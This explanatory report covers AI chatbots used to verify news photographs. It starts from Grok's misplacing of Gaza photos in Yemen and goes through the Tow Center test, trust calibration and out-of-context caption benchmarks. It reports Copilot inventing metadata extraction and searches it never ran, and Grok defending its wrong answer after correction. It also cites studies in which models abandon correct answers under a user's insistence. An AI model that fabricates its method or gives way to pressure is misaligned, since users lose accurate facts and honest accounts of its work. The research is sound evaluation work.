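# Uneven competence across text and images, and misplaced trust in AI verifiers

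## Checking pictures with a chatbot, and what it means to trust one too much

An *AI verifier* is a chatbot or other AI system that people use to judge whether a claim is true, or whether an image or video is what someone says it is. The best-known ones are the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT, from OpenAI, Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. They accept more than one *modality*, or form of information, such as text, images, video or sound. To answer questions about photographs, they use a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. A question about a rumour and a question about a photograph therefore both get a few fluent sentences in reply, even if the system is much better at answering one than the other.

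Asking a chatbot takes very little effort. Michigan Public (2025) reported that since March 2025, users of the social network X have been able to question Grok by tagging it in a reply to any post. The usual question, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025), is "Hey @Grok, is this true?"

### A photograph from Gaza City

On August 2, 2025, Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the French news agency AFP, took a picture in Gaza City of Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old, in her mother's arms. Aymeric Caron, a left-wing member of the French parliament, posted it on X the next day, and other users asked Grok where it came from. Grok answered that the child was Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and that the picture dated from October 2018. It named the photographer as Tyler Hicks of the *New York Times*, according to Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading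 fake news'* (2025). The answer spread widely, and people accused Caron of disinformation, as Orsini and Mahieddine recount in AFP's own account, *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025).

Correcting Grok did not help for long. When users challenged its answer, it replied that it relied on verified sources. Caron then supplied proof of where the photograph came from, but according to Brussels Signal, Grok replied that its "first response" had been correct and that the later references concerned "a different photo". It eventually admitted the error, but the next day it answered new questions with Yemen again. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told AFP that explaining a mistake to a chatbot does not necessarily change its next answer, because the explanation does not change its training.

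AFP also asked Le Chat about the photograph. The French company Mistral AI had trained this chatbot partly on AFP's articles, under an agreement with the agency. Le Chat placed Mariam in Yemen too. De Diesbach saw a strong bias towards Musk's politics in Grok, but that bias is not necessary to explain the mistake, because another company's chatbot made the same one.

A similar error had already led internet users to accuse the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation. On July 24, its front page carried another of al-Qattaa's photographs, of a two-year-old called Yazan in Gaza's Al-Shati refugee camp, which Grok wrongly placed in Yemen in 2016. The US senator Bernie Sanders also posted pictures of the boy, and a user asked below the post, "What year are these images from?" Grok again gave the year as 2016 and placed the pictures at a hospital in the Yemeni city of Hodeida. *False claims about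 Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) traced them to Jehad Alshrafi, who took them for the Associated Press on July 23, 2025.

Grok also misidentified a third photograph, of a girl pleading for food in a Gaza City crowd, which Abdel Kareem Hana took for the Associated Press on July 26. When a user asked "is this picture from 2014", Grok said yes and claimed that it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq. One reply dated the picture to August 10, 2014, and another gave August 11 and named a Reuters photographer. That photographer did take pictures of Yazidi refugees in 2014, but Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, found none that matched. Early on July 28 Grok corrected itself, giving the right photographer, city and date, but on July 29 it called the Iraqi origin "confirmed". An exact date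 and a photographer's name make it look as if Grok had searched an archive, and a reader can't tell from the reply that they belong to another picture.

The correct information was not hard to find. A *reverse image search*, which matches an image against stored images without needing a description in words, led DW to the Associated Press original. Journalists at the Flemish broadcaster VRT identified Yazan with what they called a simple Google search, according to the European Broadcasting Union's digest, *Fact-Check Dispatch*. The Getty Images (2025) caption for the picture of Mariam gives her name, the neighbourhood, the date and the photographer. Such information is the picture's *provenance*, meaning who made it, when, where and by what means.

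### Four questions inside "is this real?"

A user who asks whether a picture is real may want to know whether an AI system made it, whether somebody altered it, where and when it was taken, or whether the caption fits what it shows. In the Gaza case, Grok got the place and date wrong, so it wrongly told users that the caption was false. Checking that caption didn't require detecting a forgery.

An *out-of-context image* is a genuine image presented with a false caption, date, place or event. Grok's answer in effect accused Caron of posting one. The accusation was not absurd, since such images did circulate. Later the same month, according to The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World illustrated an article on hunger in Gaza with an almost ten-year-old photograph of a starving child who really was Yemeni. Lusa's *Starvation in Gaza driving misinformation on social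 media, press* (2025), a fact check by the Portuguese news agency, describes a video of a sick baby in a hospital in Pakistan, which pro-Palestinian accounts shared as footage from Gaza. Someone who dismissed every image of a starving child as an old picture from elsewhere would have been right about the one TRT World used, but wrong about the one in *Libération*.

An AI-generated image can show something that really happened. Pictures circulated of Egyptians throwing bottles of food into the sea in the hope that they would reach Gaza. In *AI-generated images of people throwing bottles of food in the sea*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found that AI had made some of the images, but that genuine videos showed people doing the same thing.

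Google's image generators embed an invisible watermark, SynthID, and Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains how a user can ask the Gemini app to look for it. Finding the watermark is good evidence that a Google model made or edited the image, but an image without it could still have come from another company's generator. The check also can't help a user decide whether a photograph shows Gaza or Yemen, because al-Qattaa's photograph of Mariam and a genuine photograph of Amal Hussain would both lack the watermark.

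Journalists learned to keep such questions apart well before chatbots could look at pictures. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, a handbook for reporters, sets out five checks:

- provenance, in the narrow sense of whether this is the original piece of content
- source, the person who created or captured it
- date
- location
- motivation, the reason for making it

The handbook puts provenance first because a reporter looking at a copy may have all the other details wrong too. It also distinguishes who captured an image from who posted it, and when it was captured from when it was uploaded.

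Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *Image, Tell me your story!*, adapt the five checks for automated systems. One example is a picture said to show an Indian aircraft evacuating people from Kabul in 2021. Fact-checkers established that it came from a US aircraft in the Philippines in 2013. They point out that researchers have mostly built different methods for different faults. Some look for inconsistencies between image and caption to catch out-of-context images, and others look for signs of forgery in the image itself to catch manipulated or fake ones.

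A system can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another because they depend on different evidence. Traces of forgery are in the picture itself, while the evidence of where a photograph comes from is mostly outside it, in an agency's archive or an earlier post. A perfect forgery detector would have judged the picture of Mariam authentic, but it could not have shown whether theCHILD was in Yemen. If a tool could find every earlier copy of a picture, it would still return nothing for an AI image made that morning, and a careless user could take the empty result to mean that the picture was authentic and new.

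Chatbots make mistakes on all of these questions. Full Fact (2026) recorded, among other mistakes, that Grok called an edited picture of the British politician Andy Burnham genuine and mistook a fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv, and that a Gemini model labelled real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. Users may not learn which of these questions the system has tried to answer. According to Google's announcement of the Gemini feature, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, the reply draws on both the watermark check and the model's "own reasoning", and there is no reason to expect these two methods to be equally reliable.

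### Trust, reliance and calibration

"People trust chatbots too much" can mean that people think too highly of chatbots or that they do what chatbots tell them. Lee and See distinguish the two in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. *Reliance* is behaviour, and here it means acting on the AI's answer, for instance by reposting a photograph or denouncing the newspaper that printed it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and an X user may think poorly of Grok but still paste its answer under an opponent's post because it is convenient.

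*Calibration* is how closely the accuracy that someone believes or states matches the actual accuracy. *Over-reliance* is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. In an invented example, a user expects a chatbot to judge about 85 of 100 pictures correctly, but it judges only about 45 correctly. That gap of 40 percentage points is a failure of calibration, and it exists before the user acts on any answer. If the user accepts 85 of the 100 answers and cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones, they will accept about 47 of the 55 wrong answers, which is over-reliance, and reject about 7 of the 45 right ones. If the user instead looked up every picture in an agency's archive before acting, over-reliance would drop to zero, but the 40-point gap would remain.

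An expectation of 85% can be reasonable, too. Perhaps the chatbot gets 85% of written claims right, and the user has learned this from months of asking about them. The figure is then accurate for text but far too high for pictures. A user who knew only the overall average would still misjudge both. With equal numbers of claims and pictures, that average is 65%, which is 20 points too low for claims and 20 points too high for pictures.

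Lee and See call the missing quality *functional specificity*, the degree to which a person's trust attaches to a particular function of a system rather than to the whole system. Their term *resolution* means the degree to which trust changes when capability changes. A person who puts a chatbot's accuracy at 85% for both text and pictures has no resolution across the two, even if one of those estimates is accurate.

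### The claim in three links

The worry about chatbots as checkers of pictures is a chain of three statements:

1. The accuracy of an AI verifier differs from one kind of task to another, and in particular between written claims and pictures.
2. Users do not track the difference.
3. As a result, they act on wrong answers.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true while the next is false. Accuracy might differ widely between text and images, and users might know it. They might not know it, yet still check every picture that matters to them. Or they might accept wrong answers about text as readily as wrong answers about pictures, in which case their beliefs about the system's strengths and weaknesses would have little to do with the problem.

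The Gaza photographs show that two chatbots could be wrong about where a news photograph came from, and that Grok could repeat the error after being corrected. This isn't enough to conclude that chatbots are less accurate with images than with text. Fact-checkers collect mistakes that have gone viral, and nobody counted the pictures that Grok placed correctly in the same weeks. The episode also includes no measure of how Grok did on written claims. Showing a difference in accuracy requires giving the same system both kinds of task and scoring the answers in the same way. The items must also be comparably hard, since a system could do worse on obscure photographs than on easy claims even if it handled images and text equally well.

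Users' posts don't show how accurate they expect a chatbot to be. The person who asked Grok "is this picture from 2014" may have trusted it greatly, or may have wanted support in an argument. Researchers have to ask people how often they think the system will be right on each kind of task, then compare the answers with its measured accuracy. If people's expectations are wrong, one possible explanation is *trust carry-over*, in which a user's experience with an AI on one task affects what they expect of it on another. This is a separate hypothesis, since users could misjudge how well a chatbot checks pictures without ever having asked it about anything else.

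The hardest part to establish is that people accept a chatbot's wrong verdicts because they overestimate its accuracy on pictures. A Portuguese foreign-affairs analyst who had publicly said that a photograph of Yazan was taken in Yemen in 2016 told Lusa that the claim came from a German journalist's post and that Grok had also validated it. The analyst also spoke of bias in the Portuguese press. Grok's answer may have been decisive, or the analyst may have already believed the claim. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available evidence, could also lead even someone with an accurate view of the system's abilities to accept a wrong verdict. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to change only what people believe about the system's accuracy on pictures, then see whether they accept fewer of its wrong answers while still accepting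 the right ones.

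## How a chatbot examines a photograph, and where it goes wrong

On October 30, 2024, Alberto Saiz photographed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, for the Associated Press. Putting the picture into Google's image search brings up news articles that ran it, many with a clear credit. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave the picture to the chatbot Perplexity and asked for the place, the date and the photographer. Perplexity got all three right, but by a much longer route, which *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes in detail.

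### From picture to verdict

A vision-language model first turns the picture into numbers. Usually a vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and computes lists of numbers from them, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. Gemma-3-12B, one of eleven open models in *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), condenses a whole picture into 256 such lists. Other models in the study have no encoder, or convert the picture into symbols from the same vocabulary as the text. In all these designs, the numbers represent what is in the picture, such as a car or brown water, but not the photographer's name or the page where the picture first appeared.

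The chatbot then describes what it has picked out. In the Valencia picture, Perplexity noted a licence plate with black characters on white and part of a blue European Union band, which suggested the car was registered in Spain. It also noted stucco walls with stone or brick trim, typical of southern Europe, and the muddy brown water for which the Valencia flood became known. It used these clues to write search queries, read the results and settled on the event and the date. It then searched for photographers who had covered that flood, and arrived at Saiz.

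All of this assumes that the model receives the picture. When Full Fact tested chatbots in 2026, some of its questions contained links to social media posts. OpenAI told Full Fact that using links instead of the image or video files mattered for interpreting the results. A chatbot that can't open the link has only the text of the question to work from.

Reverse image search tools such as Google's and TinEye instead compute a digital fingerprint from an image's colours, shapes, textures and patterns. A match leads to a page that carried the same photograph, where the caption often gives the place, date and photographer.

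A description in words fits many photographs, so a search based on one can easily return the wrong picture. In an archive of a million pictures, if each of ten details in a description ruled out half of the remaining pictures, about 980 would still fit. The search engine receives only the words, even though the chatbot may have the original photograph.

The Tow Center found a clear case of this. Sergey Ponomarev photographed a destroyed house in Azgour, Morocco, for the *New York Times* after the September 2023 earthquake. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high model, in its Deep Research mode, placed the picture in the early weeks of Russia's war on Ukraine. An Associated Press photograph by Andrew Marienko does show a kitchen in Kharkiv damaged by shelling. The phrase "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both pictures accurately but leaves out everything that distinguishes one kitchen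 from the other.

Working from clues has an advantage when a picture has never appeared online, because a fingerprint then has nothing to match. The investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation tests in June 2025, and o4-mini-high clearly performed best, ahead of Google Lens, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. Google Lens still beat most of the other chatbots. When Bellingcat repeated the trial two months later, it left out five photographs it had since published. Chatbots can also read text that a person would struggle with. Most of the systems in the Tow Center test read blurred signs in a picture of a Los Angeles protest and used them to find the exact spot.

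### The Tow Center test

Puzhakkal (2025), in *OSINT Pulse*, names the researchers as Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar. They chose ten news photographs of the kind that often attract misinformation, all taken by photojournalists from prominent agencies. They asked each chatbot whether each picture was real and what its location, date and source were. A human fact-checker could find these details fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

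The seven systems were Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT. The researchers first tested ChatGPT with o4-mini-high, then reran the test with GPT-5 after OpenAI released it in August 2025. They counted an answer as fully correct if it had the right location, date and photographer. Only 14 of the 280 answers (5%) met that standard.

Seven systems and ten photographs make 70 pairs, so 280 queries means four for each pair. The researchers probably used two versions of each picture, a downloaded file and a screenshot, and tried each with the chatbot's extended research mode on and off. CJR reports differences between the two versions and between the two modes. The four queries can't have been separate questions about authenticity, location, date and source, because a single answer had to contain three of those details to count as correct.

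GPT-5 did far better than the 5% average, but it was still fully correct only just over a quarter of the time. If it received 40 queries like the others, that is about 11 correct answers, which leaves about three among the 240 queries to the other six systems. One of those three was Perplexity's answer on the Valencia photograph, the only one of the ten that its Pro Search mode got right. GPT-5 seems to have done better partly because it occasionally appeared to run a real reverse image search and gave links to pages that contained the exact picture.

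This was a strict standard for some purposes. A user who wants to know whether a picture shows Gaza or Yemen doesn't need the photographer's name, and the chatbots did best on location, followed by date and then photographer. But the photographs were easy to identify with an image search, since reputable outlets had published all of them widely. With only ten photographs, a different selection would probably change the exact percentages, but 14 out of 280 is so low that a somewhat easier set would still give a poor result.

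All seven chatbots also labelled at least one of the ten real photographs as AI-generated. o4-mini-high mislabelled six, the most of any, although it had been the best at working out where pictures were taken in Bellingcat's geolocation trial. Some systems gave different answers for a downloaded photograph and a screenshot of it, labelling one AI-generated and the other real. Because all ten pictures were authentic, the test measured only false alarms, and a chatbot that called every picture real would have scored perfectly even if it could not detect a fake.

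### How one mistake leads to the next

Grok had much the same clues to the Valencia flood as Perplexity. Its Deep Research mode picked up the licence plate, the architecture and the water, but also the words "Venice Beach" on somebody's shirt, which led it to narrow the search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. The other clues pointed to Europe, so it answered that the photograph showed "floods in Venice, Italy".

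Each step after the shirt was reasonable. If California and Italy were the only candidates, a European licence plate would be a good reason to choose Italy. But once the chatbot has settled on Italy, a search for the date turns up dates of Venetian floods, and a search for the photographer turns up people who photographed those floods. Across the experiment, CJR found that once a chatbot had the location wrong, it often got the date and the photographer wrong too.

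A chain of this kind loses accuracy quickly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a chatbot gets the location right for 60% of photographs, the date right for half of those, and the photographer right for 40% of what remains. It will get all three right for only 12%. If a reverse image search finds the original page, all three details can come from one caption, so a weak guess about the location doesn't affect the other two.

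An error that spreads this way also produces consistent details, as Grok's error about the picture of Mariam Dawwas did, so a reader can't catch it by looking for contradictions.

GPT-5 made a different sort of mistake when it labelled a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated. Its stated reason was that a "thorough reverse search" had not found the picture with news outlets or photo agencies, and that so striking a scene would probably have appeared in the press. The picture had in fact appeared there, and the search had missed it. How much an empty result matters depends on how many real press photographs the search can find. Suppose that a fake never produces a match. If the search finds 90% of real press photographs, an empty result multiplies the odds that the picture is fake by 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten. If it finds only 5% of them, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.05), or about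 1.05, which barely changes the odds. If a genuine picture was posted only a minute ago, an empty result is no evidence that it is fake.

Empty results from watermark checks call for the same caution, and OpenAI gives journalists that warning about its own checking tool, OpenAI Verify.

Copilot gave the strangest answer in the test. Given a screenshot of a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, it claimed to have extracted EXIF metadata, the record a camera stores with a picture, although the screenshot contained none. It also listed reverse searches on three services, a Bellingcat tool that works from shadows, and a search of US copyright records. It said these checks confirmed that "John Smith" had taken the picture on June 23, 2025, at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The other mistakes in the test came from real clues or real searches that went wrong, but Copilot made up its account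 of the method. The list of checks would have reassured a careful user who read it before accepting the answer.

### When words outweigh the picture

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-Bench*, ran a large-scale test of the kind of error seen with the Venice Beach shirt. They took 5,111 photographs with legible text in the scene, such as street signs and shop names, and used an image-editing model to make four altered versions of each: one with the text removed, one with different text that suited the region, one with unrelated text, and one with a place name from another continent. They then asked 20 models for the coordinates of every version, without letting them reason in writing first.

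The median error was 282 km with the original signs and 1,347 km with the false place names. When the false name had a location on the map, the guess landed within 50 km of that location in 6.5% to 20.1% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 19.9% for Grok 4 and 6.7% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The 50 km measure is the better evidence that models follow the words, because some of the damage comes from confusing text in general. Even unrelated text made the guesses worse, by 959 km on average compared with the version without text. Ignoring signs altogether would be a poor remedy, since all 20 models did better with the original text than with the text removed. This fits the Los Angeles photograph, where blurred signs led to the right answer. A fact-checker makes the harder judgment of whether a particular piece of text is evidence of the location, as a street sign usually is and a T-shirt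 usually isn't.

Words outside the picture have a similar effect. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) tested what happens when a user contradicts what a picture plainly shows. The researchers started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 920 that all eleven of their models answered correctly, so every model began at 100%. They then argued for a wrong option. One question was about the position of the highest bird in a picture. The bird is in flight, but the researchers argued that it was sitting.

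The messages used four styles of persuasion: simple insistence on the false answer, a seemingly logical argument that misread details of the picture, a claim of expertise in image analysis, and emotional language. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the messages, and human annotators checked them. After a single message, average accuracy across all models and styles fell from 100% to 51.7%. The table gives the percentage of answers that remained correct.

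| Model | Insistence | Logical argument | Claimed expertise | Emotional language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 50.9 | 43.5 | 51.3 | 61.5 |

The researchers continued for up to four rounds, but most of the loss in accuracy came after the first message. By the end, Gemini 2.5 Pro still had 79.4% of its answers right and GPT-4o-mini had 12.0%. Accuracy on the original questions did not reliably predict resistance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered 86.9% of the 2,000 correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o, but ended at 22.0%, against 66.5% for GPT-4o. An instruction to examine the image carefully raised the four commercial models' accuracy after the first round by 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points.

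GPT-4o's results raise a doubt about what the experiment measures. Bare insistence, which gives no evidence about the bird, changed far more of the model's answers than a detailed argument did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may be the cause. If so, some wrong answers come from going along with the user and have little to do with how the model reads pictures. The distinction matters to a researcher trying to fix the model, but a user who wrongly insists that a photograph is from Yemen gets a wrong answer either way. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning and used texts designed to mislead, so the study's percentages shouldn't be read as error rates for ordinary captions.

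The wording of an innocent question can also affect the answer. In *Countering Misinformation* (2026), ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom for Iranians, interviewed an expert about Grok and images of war. The expert said that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question, so asking about the same picture in different languages can produce different answers. The expert recommended narrow requests, such as asking only for a description of what is visible. The question about the girl in Gaza City wasn't narrow in this sense and already contained the wrong year, but one exchange can't show that the wording caused Grok's mistake.

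### Why text tends to win

It would be easy to conclude that these models simply trust words more than pictures. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, found that this is often wrong. They gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with a picture that supported one answer and a passage of text that supported another. They blurred the pictures and scrambled the text by varying amounts, and measured how strongly each model favoured the text's answer. A simple formula predicted most of the variation:

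*s* = *β*<sub>T</sub>*e*<sub>T</sub> + *β*<sub>V</sub>*e*<sub>V</sub> + *π*<sub>0</sub>

Here *s* is the model's final leaning, positive if it favours the text's answer and negative if it favours the picture's. The terms *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub> are the strength of the evidence the model gets from the text alone and from the picture alone. The weights *β*<sub>T</sub> and *β*<sub>V</sub> are how much each counts when the model gets both, and *π*<sub>0</sub> is the model's leaning before it gets either.

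One of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, gave text only about two-thirds (0.675) of the weight it gave pictures. It still leaned towards the text on photographs of real-world scenes, because the evidence from the text was 2.88 times as strong. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.94, so the text contributed almost twice as much as the picture. On scanned documents, where the answer is printed in the image, the text's evidence was only 1.44 times as strong, and the model leaned towards the picture. Text usually provides stronger evidence because it states the answer outright, whereas a model has to interpret a picture.

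This explanation also fits news photographs well. A caption can name a city and a date in four words, while a picture of a child in a parent's arms may contain almost no visible evidence of either, so even a model that gave pictures more weight would tend to follow the caption. Poor image quality makes this worse. In the experiment, slightly blurring scanned documents was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the picture's answer to the text's, and many pictures on social media are compressed copies of screenshots. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in counting, where models stop correcting a false count in the question as the number of objects in the picture grows.

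The formula comes from four small models choosing between two given answers, and it fitted Gemma 3 less well than the other three. Some of text's apparent advantage may also come from its position. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) points out that when an experiment always presents picture and text in the same order, an effect of order can look like a preference for text.

The leaning that a model brings to a question, *π*<sub>0</sub>, can also override a picture when there is no misleading text. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test recognised the Vatican in a photograph of Pope Leo XIV from May 2025, but named the man as one of his predecessors, usually Francis. They then got the date and the photographer wrong too. CJR suggests tentatively that Francis seemed the likeliest answer because there are many more pictures of him online. Grok rejected the true caption of the Mariam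 Dawwas photograph, so it can't have been following the caption. An earlier, well-known photograph of a starving girl in Yemen may have influenced its answer, as the many pictures of Francis may have done in the Tow Center test.

### What a working image search would fix

A chatbot that ran a reverse image search every time and read the pages it found should not have confused the two kitchens, because the two photographs have different fingerprints even where their descriptions agree. It should also have placed the Valencia flood correctly despite the shirt. Systems with such tools do perform better. On recent claims, *DEFAME* (2024), an automated fact-checker that can use web search and reverse image search, easily beat GPT-4o working without them.

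Other failures would remain. A chatbot may not use the search tool it has, and GPT-5 often didn't when given pictures. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes the same problem with written news, after some chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers about the US capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. A chatbot with the tool can also treat an empty result as proof that a picture is fake, or report a search it never ran. Even when a search finds the photograph, some of the matching pages may be posts with a false caption. The chatbot then has to choose between conflicting text, and the picture itself may give it little help.

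Specialised tools can also be wrong. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's AI detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test are now out of date. Li and colleagues tested 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and false place names still drew every model's guesses towards the wrong location on average. But those models had to answer without searching, and companies have since released stronger ones. Google told Full Fact that the trial had used out-of-date Gemini models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact had questioned the chatbots just before publishing its articles,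 and several chatbots corrected themselves once those articles were online. Google's retest therefore can't show whether Gemini had become better at examining pictures or had found the answer online.

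## Benchmarks of real photographs with false captions

Researchers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of items with known answers, to get a firmer figure than the Tow Center's ten photographs can give. In an out-of-context benchmark, an item is usually a photograph paired with a caption, and the system has to decide whether the caption is true of the photograph. The system's score is usually its accuracy, the percentage of items it gets right. Most of these benchmarks have equal numbers of true and false pairs, so guessing scores about 50%.

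Researchers can copy true pairs of photographs and captions from news sites. For false pairs, they either collect cases that fact-checkers have exposed, which is slow, or generate them by computer. The choice matters because a model can sometimes identify the false pairs by a side effect of how researchers produced them.

### Swapping photographs between news stories

To create false photo-caption pairs in very large numbers, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, used captioned photographs from the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. They had a program give each caption a photograph from a different story. For example, a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake got a picture of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile.

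Photographs swapped at random would have been too easy to spot. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match, chose the right photograph over four random ones 97% of the time. The program therefore looked for misleading photographs, such as one that fits the caption's words or one that shows the same person at another event. The researchers also discarded false pairs that were easy to spot, until CLIP chose correctly between a caption's true and false photographs only half the time.

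The version that mixes all the matching methods has 7,264 test pairs, and *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) still uses it. When Luo and colleagues trained CLIP for the task, it classified 60% of the pairs correctly, or 66% with more training data. People also averaged 66% on a sample of 200, but they accepted 96% of the true pairs and caught only 35% of the false ones. They were told not to use search engines, and without one, a plausible photograph gives little reason to doubt its caption.

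Every caption in NewsCLIPpings accurately describes some event, so the false pairs resemble the TRT World article that illustrated hunger in Gaza with a photograph of a Yemeni child. The benchmark has no captions invented to go with a picture.

In *COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021), the system gets one photograph with two captions from different sources and has to decide whether the captions conflict. The method first finds the part of the picture that each caption describes. If both captions describe the same part but differ in meaning, it classifies the picture as out of context. On 1,700 test images, half of them out of context, the method was right 85% of the time.

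That 85% isn't comparable with the 66% on NewsCLIPpings, because a second caption adds a lot of evidence. People compare captions this way after a reverse image search finds an earlier use of the picture. The method doesn't work with only one caption, and two captions that agree may both be false.

### The text-only baseline

Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark with equal numbers of true and false pairs. Researchers then train the same kind of model on the captions alone, and it scores 75%, which is called the *text-only baseline*. Out of 100 pairs, guessing would get 50 right and reading the captions adds 25, so only the last five can be credited to the image. Someone who saw only the 80% might conclude that the model was good at checking photographs.

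The five points are a net gain, so the pictures may, for example, have corrected twelve answers and spoiled seven. The model might also use the picture on items it could have answered from the caption alone, but the score would not show this. A more direct test is to swap in unrelated pictures and count how many answers change.

A model can sometimes identify a false caption from the text alone. The caption may make a claim that is false whatever the photograph shows, so the model only has to fact-check the text. False captions may also differ from true ones in some irrelevant way, such as length or punctuation. In both cases, the score is weak evidence of how well the model interprets photographs.

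In *VERITE*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) paired each COSMOS test image with one caption and had models classify the pair as true or misleading. A model that saw only the caption scored 72.6%, while the better of two models that also saw the image scored 66.9% with the same training data. The researchers examined 200 of the items and classed 48% as false claims with a picture that merely decorated or reinforced them. One of these paired a claim that dead people had turned up to vote with a loosely related photograph.

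But on a benchmark of Twitter posts, many of them with manipulated images, the group's image-only model scored 83.7%, while a model that also used the text scored 80.5%.

### How VERITE blocks the shortcut

VERITE contains 1,000 pairs from articles by the fact-checkers Snopes and Reuters. One article concerned a picture of a collapsed railway bridge. A false caption placed the collapse in 2022, during Russia's war on Ukraine, but it had happened near Murmansk in June 2020. The researchers made three items from the case:

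- the picture with its true caption, labelled true
- the picture with the false caption, labelled miscaptioned
- the true caption with a picture of a different collapsed bridge, in Chile, labelled out-of-context

Each original picture therefore appears in one true pair and one false pair, as do nearly all the true captions. A model given only "Murmansk, June 2020" can't determine which of the two bridges the picture shows. The researchers also removed words such as "allegedly" and rewrote true and false captions in the same style.

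The best model in the 2023 study classified 52.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. The caption-only version scored 43.7%, and the image-only version 34.8%. The gain of 8.4 points over the caption-only version is modest, but it is credible evidence that the model compared the image with the caption.

The design reduces but does not eliminate the advantage of judging by the caption alone. Each false caption appears only once, always with the label "miscaptioned". A caption-only model that recognised all 338 of them and called every other caption true would also get the 338 true pairs right, scoring 67.6% without seeing a picture. In NewsCLIPpings, where every caption appears once in a true pair and once in a false one, a caption-only model can't score above 50%.

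### A high score from six numbers

Repeating the captions stops a model from relying on text alone, but other shortcuts remain. By 2024, the best systems scored about 90% on NewsCLIPpings, partly by using evidence from the web. Other researchers had collected this evidence by searching with each picture to find text about it, and with each caption to find related pictures. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), from the same group as VERITE, examined how much understanding such a score required.

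They reduced each item to six numbers measuring how similar the picture, the caption and the web evidence were to one another. A small classifier using only these numbers scored 90.0%, while SNIFFER, a much more complex system with a language model, scored 88.4%. The similarity between picture and caption alone was enough to score 80.7%. Luo and colleagues had filtered their fakes against a smaller version of CLIP, but the larger version used to compute these numbers could still distinguish many of them from real pairs.

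The web evidence helped because the true pairs came from large news sites. A search for the picture often found the original article, whose text closely matched the caption. For a false pair, the search found text about a different subject from the caption's. Fact-checkers also look for the original article, so this approach is partly legitimate. But the classifier measured only how closely the caption resembled the text from the search, and a false caption can closely resemble the true one.

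On VERITE, the classifier scored 80.5% when separating true pairs from true captions with the wrong picture, but only 51.2%, about the same as guessing, when separating true pairs from miscaptioned pictures. It caught 12.4% of the miscaptioned pictures. "A starving girl in Gaza" and "a starving girl in Yemen" are very similar as texts, and either fits a photograph of a starving girl, so a measure of similarity misses the difference in country.

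### Full stops in Nepali captions

The most extreme text-only result comes from Khatiwada (2026), in *NEPOOC-M*, which introduces a benchmark from Nepal. It has 545 images, each with one true and one false caption, mostly taken from fact-checking articles. About 79% of the captions are in Nepali, 14% are in English, and the rest mix the two. A model that read only the captions scored 94.65, and the best model that also saw the images scored 94.56. (These are macro-F1 scores, which average performance on the two classes and here almost equal accuracy.)

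Khatiwada found that punctuation explains this result, so it does not prove that language models can spot false captions in Nepali without looking at the picture. Of the true captions, 97.8% end in a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, the danda, compared with 10.8% of the false ones. A rule that calls a caption true if it ends in either mark, and false otherwise, would be right for about 93.5% of the collection.

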